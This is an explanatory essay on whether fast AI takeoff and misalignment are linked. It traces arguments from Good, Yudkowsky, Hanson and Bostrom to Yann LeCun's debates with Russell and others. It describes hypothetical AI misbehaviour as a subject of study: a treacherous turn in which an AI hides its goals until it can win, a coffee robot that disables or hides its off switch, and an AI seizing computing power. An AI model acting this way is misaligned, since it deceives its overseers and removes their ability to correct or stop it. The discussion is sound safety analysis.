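# Are fast AI takeoff and misalignment linked? Yann LeCun's argument and the replies to it

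## What fast takeoff and misalignment mean, and how they could be linked

Many arguments that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe claim both that AI may go from roughly human ability to something far beyond it before anyone can respond, and that it may pursue goals its makers never intended. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was later chief AI scientist at Meta, rejects both claims. A commenter under Zvi Mowshowitz's *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* (2023) quotes him as calling the "hard takeoff scenario" "utterly impossible". In remarks collected in the forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he says he expects engineers to make AI safe through "iterative refinement", as they did with cars and aeroplanes. His critics think he underrates one or both dangers. Part of the disagreement is whether the two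 dangers are linked. If they are, someone who changes her mind about how fast AI will advance may also have to change her mind about its goals.

### Takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff, also called a hard takeoff or "foom", lasts minutes to months, which is too short for institutions to respond. A slow takeoff lasts years or more, and weaker but already important systems come first.

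How long takeoff lasts is a separate matter from when it starts. Someone could expect human-level AI next year followed by a slow takeoff, or human-level AI in 2090 followed by a takeoff that lasts a weekend. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, LeCun says there is no question in his mind that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. He denies that this will happen in a sudden jump.

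"Minutes to months" is a wide range, and people misunderstand each other because of it. The commenter who quoted LeCun's "utterly impossible" agreed that the most extreme takeoffs were very unlikely. But he read LeCun as also ruling out takeoffs of several months, which he thought had a real chance of happening. The difference matters because a few months may be long enough for a company to notice something odd in its own systems but too short for a legislature to act.

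"Far beyond human ability" may also lack a definite meaning. LeCun objects, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, that intelligence is a collection of skills with no single scale on which to rank them. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, sensibly replies that houses also differ in many respects, yet a mansion can still be preferable to a shack. He asks only whether AI outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, strategy, engineering and persuasion. That seems the right test for takeoff too, though it doesn't settle exactly when takeoff begins, since a system can be far ahead in one skill and behind in another. When an Anthropic mathematician announced in November 2026 that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem,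 with the help of the company's model Claude, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), that fully autonomous driving still did not exist.

The best-known route to a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each improvement makes the next one easier. This process could cause runaway growth in ability, called an intelligence explosion, but it need not. Suppose the first round of improvement takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before. The rounds then last 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 years and so on, so any number of them fits within two years. If instead the remaining problems get harder as fast as the AI gets better at solving them, every round takes a full year. Ten rounds then take ten years, which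 is a slow takeoff even though AI is doing the work. Real research would run short of chips, electricity and time for experiments long before the number of rounds approached infinity, but the disagreement about speed is largely about whether the rounds get shorter, and by how much.

### Misalignment and correction

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend. For example, a company may want people to be glad they watched its video feed, but it has no good way to measure gladness, so its engineers train the feed to maximise viewing time. Anger and worry keep people watching, so the feed learns to serve more of both. Misalignment differs from misuse, in which the system does what a person with bad intentions wants. It also differs from incompetence, because the feed is very good at the task its engineers set. Several commenters under Mowshowitz's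 post raise a version of this example against LeCun because he worked at Facebook, which has its own recommendation system.

Correction means noticing that a system behaves in unintended ways, and stopping or fixing it before the harm is irreversible. A video feed can be corrected at any point, because viewers complain, researchers measure the effect, and engineers can change the feed's target or switch it off, though the company may not want to. Warning shots, which are limited failures that show a danger before it becomes catastrophic, help a great deal.

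The feed does nothing to stop its engineers from changing it, but a more capable system might. Carlsmith compares ordinary accidents to nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't *trying* to avoid being cleaned up. An agent that plans and understands its own situation may well try to resist correction, because power and continued operation are useful for almost any goal. He therefore focuses on AI that seeks power in unintended ways and leaves milder misalignment aside. LeCun replies that a desire to dominate has to be built into a system, and that nobody has reason to build it in.

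### Four things "linked" can mean

LeCun has discussed speed and goals on various occasions, so any account of how he connects them has to be pieced together from separate statements. He came closest to stating the connection in a single sentence in Seoul in October 2026, as 박 (2026) reports for a Korean news site in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said that because AI evolves gradually and in several fields, no super-powered AI can suddenly appear and rule humanity. This argument ties safety to slow progress and leaves out the AI's goals. Other writers are often no more explicit about the connection, and "linked" can mean at least four things.

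The claim that fast takeoff and misalignment are linked might mean that catastrophe requires both. On this view, a system with the intended goals would not turn on its makers however fast it improved, and people would catch a misaligned system that improved slowly. Someone who doubts either fast takeoff or misalignment would therefore doubt the catastrophe. LeCun argues roughly this way in his interview with Fridman, where he lists the sudden arrival of superintelligence and the wish to take over among the assumptions behind the doom scenarios, and rejects both. But the two dangers may be unrelated even if catastrophe requires both, so this requirement is no reason to think that either makes the other more probable.

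Carlsmith denies that catastrophe needs a fast takeoff. His argument has six steps:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans, and understands what gaining power would involve.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy it.
3. It is much harder to build versions that never seek power in unintended ways than to build versions that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy.
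4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and cause enormous damage.
5. This grows until humanity as a whole has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

None of the steps mentions speed. Carlsmith says people sometimes treat a sudden takeoff as essential to the case for concern, but he does not. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post describes a slow disaster driven mostly by ordinary economic incentives, in which no single AI seizes control. If such scenarios are at all plausible, an argument against fast takeoff addresses only part of the risk.

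A second meaning is that speed makes misalignment worse, because it removes the time for correction. In a slow takeoff, a flaw shows up in a weak system, people complain, and engineers repair it and carry the repair over to the next system. In a fast takeoff, a system with the same flaw has surpassed its makers before the first complaint arrives. By then it may have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor, human or AI, to overcome all opposition. This link requires speed to make unintended goals more harmful, but not more common.

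LeCun seems to accept this link and find it reassuring. He tells Fridman that a slightly wrong design will not kill everyone, because engineers will work progressively and correct the guardrails when they prove inadequate. This argument depends on there being enough time to make corrections, so anyone who relies on it should worry more if takeoff starts to look fast. LeCun has other grounds for optimism, including his view that AI will have no drive to dominate, and those could still hold if takeoff is fast. Even years of warning are of little use if the flaw stays hidden during testing, or if the companies that see it are afraid of falling behind their rivals.

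The two dangers could also have a common cause, which would make both more likely even if neither caused the other. One possibility is a new and very general ability to plan and to solve unfamiliar problems. A system with that ability would be good at AI research, which speeds up takeoff. It would also be good at finding ways to satisfy its training target that its makers never thought of, which is how misalignment often begins. Someone who expects no such breakthrough can think both dangers unlikely for the same reason. This may be true of LeCun, who expects continuous progress by many groups and no moment at which somebody discovers "the secret". If so, his two reassurances are less independent than they look, and both would weaken if he were wrong about the breakthrough.

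Finally, each danger might make the other less likely. A misaligned AI might refuse to build a more capable successor because the successor might not share its goals. Or people might hold back systems they cannot trust. In a remark that appears in the discussion of Mowshowitz's post, LeCun suggests that the worst that can happen is that researchers find no good way to make the systems safe and therefore don't deploy them. Misalignment would then prevent the takeoff. A commenter there points out that this describes people seeing a threat and stopping, which is different from there being no threat. How plausible this is depends on how much warning people get and how reliably a company like Meta would stop. Several of these links could hold at once, and they could have opposing effects.

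### Notation

Let F stand for a fast takeoff and M for misalignment. M needs some care. If it covered every unintended goal in every system, the video feed would already have made it certain. So M here means that AI systems at or beyond human level have unintended goals serious enough to cause a catastrophe if nobody corrects them. P(F) is the probability of a fast takeoff, and P(M given F) is the probability of misalignment supposing that a fast takeoff happens. The probability of getting both is

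P(F and M) = P(F) × P(M given F).

Two events are independent when learning that one occurs leaves the probability of the other unchanged. P(M given F) then equals P(M), and multiplying the two separate probabilities gives the probability that both occur. If learning that one occurs raises or lowers the probability of the other, the events are dependent. Dependence is mutual even when causation isn't. Ice on the road and frozen pipes, for example, are each evidence of the other, though neither causes the other. Carlsmith applies the same rule to his longer argument, judging each of the six steps on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true.

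Misalignment is normally more likely given a fast takeoff than it is overall if the two share a cause, and less likely if each hinders the other. A fast takeoff also leaves less time to correct a misaligned system. This may not change the probability of misalignment, but it makes a misaligned system more likely to cause a catastrophe. If catastrophe requires both fast takeoff and misalignment, it can be no more likely than the two occurring together, however they are related.

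Saying that two events are interdependent is different from saying that they are unlikely to happen together. Two independent events may be unlikely to both happen merely because each is rare, and events that are strongly dependent may still be quite likely to both happen. For given values of P(F) and P(M), multiplying them as if the two dangers were independent gives too low a value for P(F and M) if the dangers tend to occur together, and too high a value if each makes the other less likely.

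If either fast takeoff or misalignment could cause catastrophe without the other, the relevant quantity is the probability of at least one of them, which is P(F) + P(M) − P(F and M). For given values of P(F) and P(M), this probability falls as the two become more likely to occur together. Learning that they tend to occur together should therefore alarm someone who thinks catastrophe needs both, but slightly reassure someone who thinks either is enough.

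## 1965 to 2014: The argument that speed makes misaligned goals fatal

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, connected runaway improvement with the goals of machines as early as 1959, in an IBM lecture called *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. He argued that a good enough machine could design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought this might bring utopia or exterminate the human race, so the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. Turing had already said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip us and probably take control (quoted in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*), and Good explained how they might get so far ahead.

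The famous version of the argument comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by Good (1966), which people usually date to 1965. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

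Gizmodo points out that people who quote this passage often leave out the condition about docility. They also leave out the paper's opening sentence, in which Good says that human survival depends on building such a machine early. So he wanted the explosion to happen, provided the machine was docile. He doesn't say how long the explosion would take, or that a quicker one would make docility harder to achieve. The condition is also a little circular, because a machine that isn't docile has no reason to give honest advice about how to control it. People would have to get its goals roughly right before asking for its help.

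### Yudkowsky and Hanson, 2008

Speed became central to the argument in late 2008, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated intelligence explosions on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts.

Yudkowsky starts from the fact that processes that improve other things have hardly ever improved themselves. Cats don't redesign the evolutionary process that shaped them, and scientists build on one another's discoveries with much the same brains as the first farmers. An AI that rewrote its own code would break this pattern. In his post *Hard Takeoff*, he compares such self-improvement to reinvesting the returns on a bond. If the investment stays constant, the total return grows linearly (y = mt), but if the investor buys more bonds with the returns, it grows exponentially (dy/dt =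 my).

He thought self-improvement would either peter out or explode, because a steady climb at a pace humans could follow would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. In another post, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. Each splitting atom caused, on average, k further atoms to split. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Enrico Fermi calculated that the pile would reach k = 1 between the 56th and 57th layers, so adding one more layer of the same material would turn a reaction that dies out into one that grows.

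A commenter under *Hard Takeoff* replies that m can take any value, so the equation doesn't distinguish fast growth from slow. This seems right. Money in a savings account also grows exponentially, but slowly. Yudkowsky needs a further reason to expect a large m, and he offers several. One is that an AI might suddenly gain far more computing power. He imagines an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make its planned changes, but then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made it only ten times faster, the fifty years would shrink to five, and every later improvement would also run on the larger pool of computers.

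Hanson asked why anyone should believe this of AI and not of ordinary tools. He imagined a company, UberTool, that uses its tools to make better tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and emerges only when it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought the team fell short because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

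Hanson mainly denied that the explosion would be local. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes his description of a local explosion, in which a single AI and a small team start with a tiny share of the world's resources and find a big innovation in software architecture. During the debate, he listed conditions that let one competitor pull far ahead, such as a design whose quality depends on a few crucial choices, or early wins that make later wins easier. Information leaks and shared standards have the opposite effect. He thought the winners in farming and industry gained smaller leads than those in early life, mainly because information had come to leak more easily.

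The blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, about a later debate, describes Hanson as expecting gradual progress, with many people improving many technologies over decades or centuries. But by Yudkowsky's account, Hanson also extrapolated from earlier jumps in growth to a world economy that doubles every month. Most institutions couldn't keep up with that, even if thousands of firms shared the gains and none was far ahead.

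Yudkowsky replied that AI systems would find it hard to share their improvements, because programs with different architectures store what they learn in incompatible forms. An AI could change its own code more easily than it could sell the change to a differently built AI. This was a fair description of AI in 2008, but it is much less accurate now that rival companies build language models on broadly similar architectures and developers can train one model on another's output.

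The two men disagreed less about how speed affects the importance of an AI's goals. Yudkowsky accepted that every condition on Hanson's list affects how much, and how soon, people need to worry about those goals. He objected only to the suggestion that a dominant AI must be bad, since an AI could be more powerful than everyone else and still not kill people or order them about. If one system will overpower all the others, its goals matter a great deal.

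Hanson and Yudkowsky also briefly discussed a two-year takeoff. Hanson said that if people could see the AI after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secret for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of. If the project stayed secret, even a takeoff this slow could give people no more warning than a fast one. People have to correct the AI after they notice the danger and before they lose the ability to act, and secrecy can shorten that time as much as speed does.

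Yudkowsky's worry about goals doesn't depend on one system getting far ahead of the others, because he thought humans would lose out even if many AIs improved together. The AIs might learn to adopt one another's insights, but nobody can install an insight in a human brain. An AI that thinks thousands of times faster than humans would gain nothing by pausing to explain its ideas to them, unless it wanted to help them for their own sake.

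His reason for expecting bad goals doesn't depend on speed either. He thought that very few of the goals an AI could have would lead to a future people want, and that programmers would miss those few unless they aimed with great care. If they taught an AI to value happiness by showing it pictures of smiling people, it might fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. He uses speed to explain why they couldn't fix the mistake afterwards. "You can't count on warning, or time to react," he writes, comparing the problem to a nuclear accident that releases a lethal dose of radiation before anyone draws a breath.

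He also suggested a common cause of fast takeoff and misalignment, though he didn't call it that. In the trajectory he feared most, programmers who don't really understand intelligence build a crude but fast mind that improves itself until it sets off an intelligence explosion. Their ignorance makes the explosion hard to foresee and the goals hard to get right. Programmers with a deep understanding could build an AI whose goals survive its own modifications. Their insight would speed its progress, but the AI would refuse some improvements until somebody had verified that its goals would stay intact. In a third possibility, researchers push an AI smoothly up to average human ability because it can't improve itself. He thought this less likely, and said that if it happened, it would count somewhat against him.

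### Bostrom's equation

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, built a longer argument out of these ideas in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI at about human level improves until it is far beyond human level, probably quite quickly.
2. The project that gets there first gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. The AI's goals are not what its makers intended, because intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals and good goals are hard to specify.
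4. The AI hides this for as long as people could still stop it.
5. Once it is strong enough, it acts on its real goals, and nobody can correct it.

For the speed of takeoff Bostrom gives an equation, which *Superintelligence 6*, an online guide to the relevant chapter, sets out:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. A hundred good engineers working on a new program full of obvious flaws will improve it quickly, because optimization power is high and recalcitrance is low. The same engineers might spend a year on a mature program and barely improve it.

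At first nearly all the effort comes from people. Bostrom calls the point at which the system starts to do most of the work itself the *crossover*. Suppose that after the crossover the system does all of it, with an effort proportional to its intelligence. Write I for intelligence and cI for optimization power, where c is a constant, and suppose recalcitrance stays fixed at R. Then

dI/dt = cI / R, so I(t) = I₀e^(ct/R),

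where I₀ is the system's intelligence at the start. This is Yudkowsky's reinvested bond again, with c/R in place of m. Intelligence doubles every 0.69 × R/c units of time. If c/R is 0.1 per day, it doubles about once a week and grows a thousandfold in ten weeks, which is a fast takeoff. If c/R is 0.1 per month, it doubles about every seven months, and growing a thousandfold takes nearly six years. So someone can accept that AI will improve itself exponentially and still expect a slow takeoff.

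Recalcitrance may change as the system gets smarter. If it rises in proportion to intelligence, it cancels the effect of the added intelligence, and intelligence grows linearly. If it falls, growth is faster than exponential. The equation is consistent with all these cases, so we can't use it to work out which one we are in.

It also treats intelligence as a single quantity, which LeCun denies. The constant-recalcitrance case partly avoids this problem if the variable I measures only how good a system is at improving AI. But then a system could become a thousand times better at AI research without becoming a thousand times better at persuasion or running a factory. The argument depends on those other abilities too, because an AI that is good only at research can't easily overcome an army.

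Bostrom thought a slow takeoff was the least likely kind. According to *Superintelligence 6*, his fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, his moderate one months or years, and his slow one decades or centuries, so a three-year takeoff would be slow in the previous section's terms but moderate in his. In a critique posted with *Superintelligence 6*, the critic calls the chapter's case for faster takeoffs weak. One reason to expect low recalcitrance was that a new AI could exploit spare computing power and existing written knowledge. The critic thinks AI developers have probably used up both, and that each gives only a single boost anyway. If so, the case depends on a huge rise in optimization power, first because more people join the project and later because the AI improves itself.

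### From a lead to a decisive advantage

Speed matters most in the step from takeoff to a decisive strategic advantage. Suppose two projects follow the same exponential curve and one is six months ahead. If intelligence doubles every week, the leader is 26 doublings ahead, which makes it about 67 million times as capable at whatever the curve measures, and the rival is effectively no competition. If intelligence doubles every two years, the same six-month lead makes it only about 19 per cent more capable.

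The calculation assumes that the rival can't copy the leader, which Hanson disputed. If every improvement leaks within a week, a leader whose capability doubles weekly is never more than twice as capable as its rival. Leaks would therefore make a fast takeoff much less important strategically, though institutions would still have very little time to respond. I think this is the most useful point from Hanson's side of the debate, and he was still raising related objections in 2023.

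A slow takeoff could also produce a decisive advantage if one company or government controlled most of the world's advanced chips, or if an AI system seized computing power and then defended it against other AIs. These routes require more than a short head start, and they give rivals and governments longer to react.

### Goals and concealment

Bostrom argues that a very intelligent AI could have terrible goals. He bases this on the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A brilliant system could care only about making paperclips. It would understand that people dislike this without caring, just as a person can understand chess without wanting to play it.

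The thesis is about what is possible, and speed plays no part in it. It rules out the hope that an AI will become kind simply by becoming clever, but it gives no probability that AI will have bad goals. Someone could accept it and still think that engineers will nearly always succeed in giving AI the goals they want. To argue that misalignment is likely, Bostrom also needs the claim that good goals are hard to specify, as in Yudkowsky's example of the smiling faces.

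Testing might not reveal the problem, because an AI could make a *treacherous turn*. An AI with unintended goals may realise that people will change it or switch it off if they discover those goals. It therefore cooperates while it is weak and stops when it is strong enough to win. Until then, its behaviour may look just like that of an AI with the intended goals.

Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a new system is misaligned. If a misaligned system would always hide it, then passing every test leaves the chance at 30 per cent, because the system would have passed either way. If it would slip up in testing half the time, passing lowers the chance to about 18 per cent. A good record is therefore less reassuring the better a system can pretend, and a more capable system can probably pretend better.

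None of this requires a fast takeoff. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, AI improves gradually over years and decades. A driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic, investigators blame the system's poor judgement, and smarter systems make fewer such mistakes. People conclude from long experience that smarter AI is safer AI. This is true of accidents caused by incompetence, but it could be badly wrong about an AI that is waiting for an opportunity to act on bad goals. Warning shots would help only if some early failures came from bad goals and people recognised that.

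Speed also matters when the AI stops pretending, because it has to be strong enough to win. A fast takeoff could carry it past all its rivals in a few weeks. In a slow takeoff, it might spend years among systems of similar ability, some of which people could use to monitor it, and it might never get far enough ahead to act alone. It would then have to cooperate with other misaligned systems, or wait until people had handed over so much power that it no longer needed to seize any.

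## From 2019: LeCun's case against both dangers

In Bostrom's scenario, a misaligned AI cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it can win. LeCun doubts that it would want to win. He gave his reasons in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a September 2019 opinion piece in Scientific American written with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. He made most of his arguments about takeoff speed in 2023.

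### Intelligence without a wish to dominate

LeCun and Zador think people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in human evolution. Among our primate ancestors, cleverness helped an individual rise in the group and leave more offspring. But intelligence "does not provide the goal itself, merely the means to achieve it". Natural selection supplied the goals, because animals that didn't try to survive left few descendants. AI never went through natural selection, so it doesn't need a survival instinct, and its intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

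Among other clever animals, they note, female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, and orangutans mostly live alone. Males of both species sometimes fight, mainly over females, so LeCun and Zador suggest that the wish to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

The claim that intelligence doesn't supply goals is very close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but LeCun and Zador infer from it that AI will have the goals people give it. That follows only if engineers nearly always succeed in giving an AI the goals they meant. Elephants show that a clever animal can lack the drive to dominate, but engineers won't build AI by copying elephants, so whether they succeed depends on what their actual methods produce.

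### A robot that fetches coffee

When LeCun shared the article on Facebook, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that an AI could become dangerous without any drive to dominate. He described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off before it fetches the coffee, and the robot has a button that switches off the person.

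Suppose the coffee is worth 1 point and the person would switch the robot off with probability p. The robot's expected score is 1 − p if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button, so it does better by pressing, however small p is. The robot has no hatred and no survival instinct, but it can't fetch the coffee if it is off. Staying on is an *instrumental* goal, meaning the robot pursues it for the sake of something else.

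LeCun answered with five safeguards:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to stay on, and people can switch it off.
2. Its designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine open-ended goals without safeguards.
3. If it behaves badly in a way nobody foresaw, they can add new terms to its objective, much as education and law reshape what people want.
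4. Even the cleverest machine is open to physical attack. A virus is far less intelligent than a person, but it can still kill one.
5. A second machine, built only to neutralise the first, would win every time if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

The second safeguard works in Russell's example. If the designers subtract c points for pressing the button, pressing is worth 1 − c, and the robot leaves the person alone whenever c is greater than p. LeCun compared leaving out such a term to building a car without brakes.

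But the robot could also hide its off switch, lock the kitchen door or persuade the person that switching it off would be cruel. A penalty for pressing one button wouldn't cover any of these. Zador inadvertently gave another example when he argued that a sufficiently powerful robot wouldn't need to kill anyone, because it could put an impenetrable force field around its switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to prevent. Richard Mallah, another participant, said there were too many such caveats for designers to write each one into the objective.

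LeCun also argued that instrumental goals are much weaker than hard-wired ones, since otherwise orangutans would try to dominate too. But perhaps orangutans don't work out what they could gain by controlling a forest. An AI that is good at long-term planning would be more likely to notice such gains, so its instrumental goals might become stronger as it became more capable.

The debate was mostly about goals, but several of LeCun's safeguards depend on speed. The first two could work at any takeoff speed if the robot's tasks have clear end points and its designers foresaw the right dangers. The third works only if people have time to see the bad behaviour and change the objective while they still can. The fourth is plausible against a machine in one building, but much less plausible against one spread across thousands of data centres. The fifth requires the guard to have roughly as much computing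 power as the machine it guards against, which is likely if many developers advance together and unlikely if one system is far ahead. Even with equal computing power, a guard that must anticipate everything a general planner might try can't be very specialised.

### Facebook's objectives

LeCun cited Facebook, his employer, as evidence that people can correct bad objectives. He said it had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell thought this proved his own point, because a company full of capable engineers had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. LeCun found the episode unremarkable because, in his view, people take measures against bad side effects when they appear.

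The example supports both men, since Facebook chose the wrong objective and then changed it. But its system did not resist the change, so the episode is poor evidence about systems that can plan.

LeCun then said he and Russell might agree that nobody can predict all the consequences of an objective, so people must be able to update it and must do so whenever bad effects emerge. He thought they disagreed about how likely people were to accidentally build a system that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had an objective they somehow couldn't modify.

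Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and acted as a sort of moderator, worried about this. When the agents were weak humans, he said, a bad objective did limited, local damage. A more powerful agent can more easily exploit gaps in its rules and does more harm when it does, which leaves little time or warning. Bengio was describing a gradual increase in power, so even if LeCun is right that there will be no sudden jump, each mistake may do more harm than the last and leave less time to fix it.

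Bengio also suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, but that Russell would not. A 0.1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people means eight million expected deaths, so two people could agree on that probability and still disagree about whether to worry.

### 2023: Gradual progress and the option of stopping

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. LeCun and Andrew Ng, founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, opposed the pause in a conversation published as *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*. LeCun again criticized the idea that people could be smart enough to build superintelligence but not smart enough to give it good objectives, which he called a very strong assumption.

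The argument is weaker than it sounds, because engineers get much better feedback about a system's ability than about its goals. A chess program that is bad at chess loses, but an assistant that prioritizes looking helpful over being helpful may do well in every test its makers can think of. People could therefore keep improving a system's ability while remaining badly mistaken about its goals.

That April, in an exchange with Yudkowsky on Twitter, LeCun compared superhuman AI to corporations, which can do more than any individual and which the law keeps in check. His critics answered that the law hadn't always kept corporations in check. The East India Company, for example, raised armies and took over large parts of Asia. Yudkowsky also doubted that corporations are superhuman in the relevant way, since it wasn't clear to him that all of Meta's employees together surpassed the mathematician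 John von Neumann in every kind of brilliance. A company can do thousands of things at once, but its cleverest plan is usually one that a human thought of and other humans can understand. Corporate law also developed over centuries of scandals, and an AI that improves within months wouldn't leave that much time.

If LeCun's confidence about speed is justified, it answers this last worry. But the commenter who objected to his phrase "utterly impossible" gave a takeoff lasting months a probability of more than 10 per cent, depending on the definition. The objection seems fair, because the reasons to doubt that an AI could transform itself over a weekend, such as the time needed to run experiments and obtain chips, are much weaker when the period is eight months.

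LeCun came close to connecting speed and safety in June 2023, when he answered a question from the BBC. According to 21st Century Chronicle, he said that AI would advance gradually and might reach the power of a rat's brain, but that such an AI wouldn't take over the world and would run in a data centre with an off switch. He added, "And if you realise it's not safe you just ..."

These remarks, combined with what he said in 2019 and elsewhere in 2023, suggest the following argument. It is a reconstruction, and LeCun might word some of the steps differently:

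1. AI gains ability gradually, so weak systems come well before powerful ones.
2. Faults in a system's goals show up while the system is still weak.
3. People notice the faults, and the system can't stop them from changing it or switching it off.
4. Engineers then either find a fix that still works in more capable systems, or they don't build or release those systems.
5. So no AI becomes powerful enough to cause a catastrophe while it has goals that would lead it to cause one.

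The first step, a slow takeoff, supports the rest of the argument because noticing and fixing faults takes time. But it isn't enough. The second step is doubtful because some faults have no effect until an AI is capable enough. An AI that can't make long-term plans can't plan to avoid being switched off, whatever its goals are. Years of testing AI as intelligent as a rat might teach people a lot about its faults but almost nothing about treacherous turns.

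Withholding unsafe systems could also be harder than LeCun implies. Mallah pointed out in 2019 that companies have strong economic reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough. A company might also be unsure whether a fault is serious. LeCun's answer, "you just don't build it", works best when the danger is obvious, everyone agrees about it and no one gains much by going ahead.

His support for open-source AI complicates his argument. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he calls the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else". Open release would help prevent one developer from getting far ahead, which supports the first step. But once thousands of people have copies of a system, its developer can't withdraw it or switch them all off, so the fault is harder to correct if it shows up only after release. Openness would still let more people look for the fault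 and build defences against it, so the overall effect on safety isn't obvious.

### Jet engines

LeCun's favourite comparison is with aviation. In *Yann LeCun*, an interview TIME published in 2023, he says that people like Yudkowsky imagine engineers turning on a superintelligent system that is slightly wrong and immediately losing control of it. He compares this to building the first transatlantic jet in 1960, putting a thousand people in it without any tests, and hoping it doesn't blow up. He says that real engineers test things, and that it took decades of fine tuning to make airliners extremely safe. An outsider who can imagine a hundred ways for an engine to explode, he argues, still doesn't know how to build a reliable one.

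LeCun is right that outsiders can easily underestimate engineers. Someone in 1930 who listed every possible engine failure might reasonably have concluded that mass air travel would never be safe. She would have been wrong, because engineers found solutions that she couldn't have thought of.

But *TIME*'s editors added a note to his answer, saying that thousands of passengers had died in the trial and error that led to today's aviation safety. Testing didn't prevent every disaster, and aviation became safe partly because investigators could examine the wreckage and the rest of the world could change its aircraft. If an AI permanently disempowered humanity, nobody would be able to learn from the failure and fix it. The comparison therefore works only if the early failures of AI are small enough to survive, and LeCun needs to show that they will be.

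The timescale is also awkward for LeCun. If AI safety needs decades of refinement, as airliners did, even a slow takeoff of five years would be too short. He could reply that the refinement has already begun with today's systems, or that software is quicker to change than aircraft. Both replies are plausible, but he would need to show that safety work on current AI carries over to the very different kind he expects. He also tells *TIME* that engineers haven't begun to solve the problem, because they don't yet have a good design for a superintelligent system.

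### Building the guardrails in

LeCun has proposed such a design, and he calls systems of this kind *objective-driven*. He described the design in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, and defended it in June 2023 at the Munk Debate in Toronto. There he and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell debated Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark, arguing that AI poses no existential threat.

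A language model produces text one piece at a time, and its developers train it to avoid harmful answers. This training usually works on requests like those the model has seen, but people keep finding unusual requests that get round it. An objective-driven system would instead plan each action as follows:

1. It forms an estimate of the current state of the world, s₀.
2. A *world model* predicts what would happen after each possible action, so that the next state is sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ), where aₜ is the action at time t.
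3. A *cost module* gives each predicted state a score, with higher scores for worse states.
4. The system searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost, and carries it out.

The cost has a part for the task and a part for the guardrails, so in simplified form the system minimises

total cost = Σ [task cost(sₜ) + guardrail cost(sₜ)].

Suppose the coffee robot could take 20 seconds by knocking a child out of the way, or 30 seconds by walking round her. The task cost is the number of seconds, and the guardrail adds 1,000 for hurting someone. The total cost is 1,020 for knocking her aside and 30 for walking round her, so the robot walks round. It makes this comparison every time it acts, including in situations its designers never thought of. LeCun tells TIME that a system like this cannot, "by construction", produce an output that breaks its guardrails.

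Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* describes LeCun's preferred method for the world model, JEPA (Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture), which predicts an abstract summary of what will happen and ignores unpredictable detail. The robot has to predict whether the child will step into its path, but not how each of her hairs will move.

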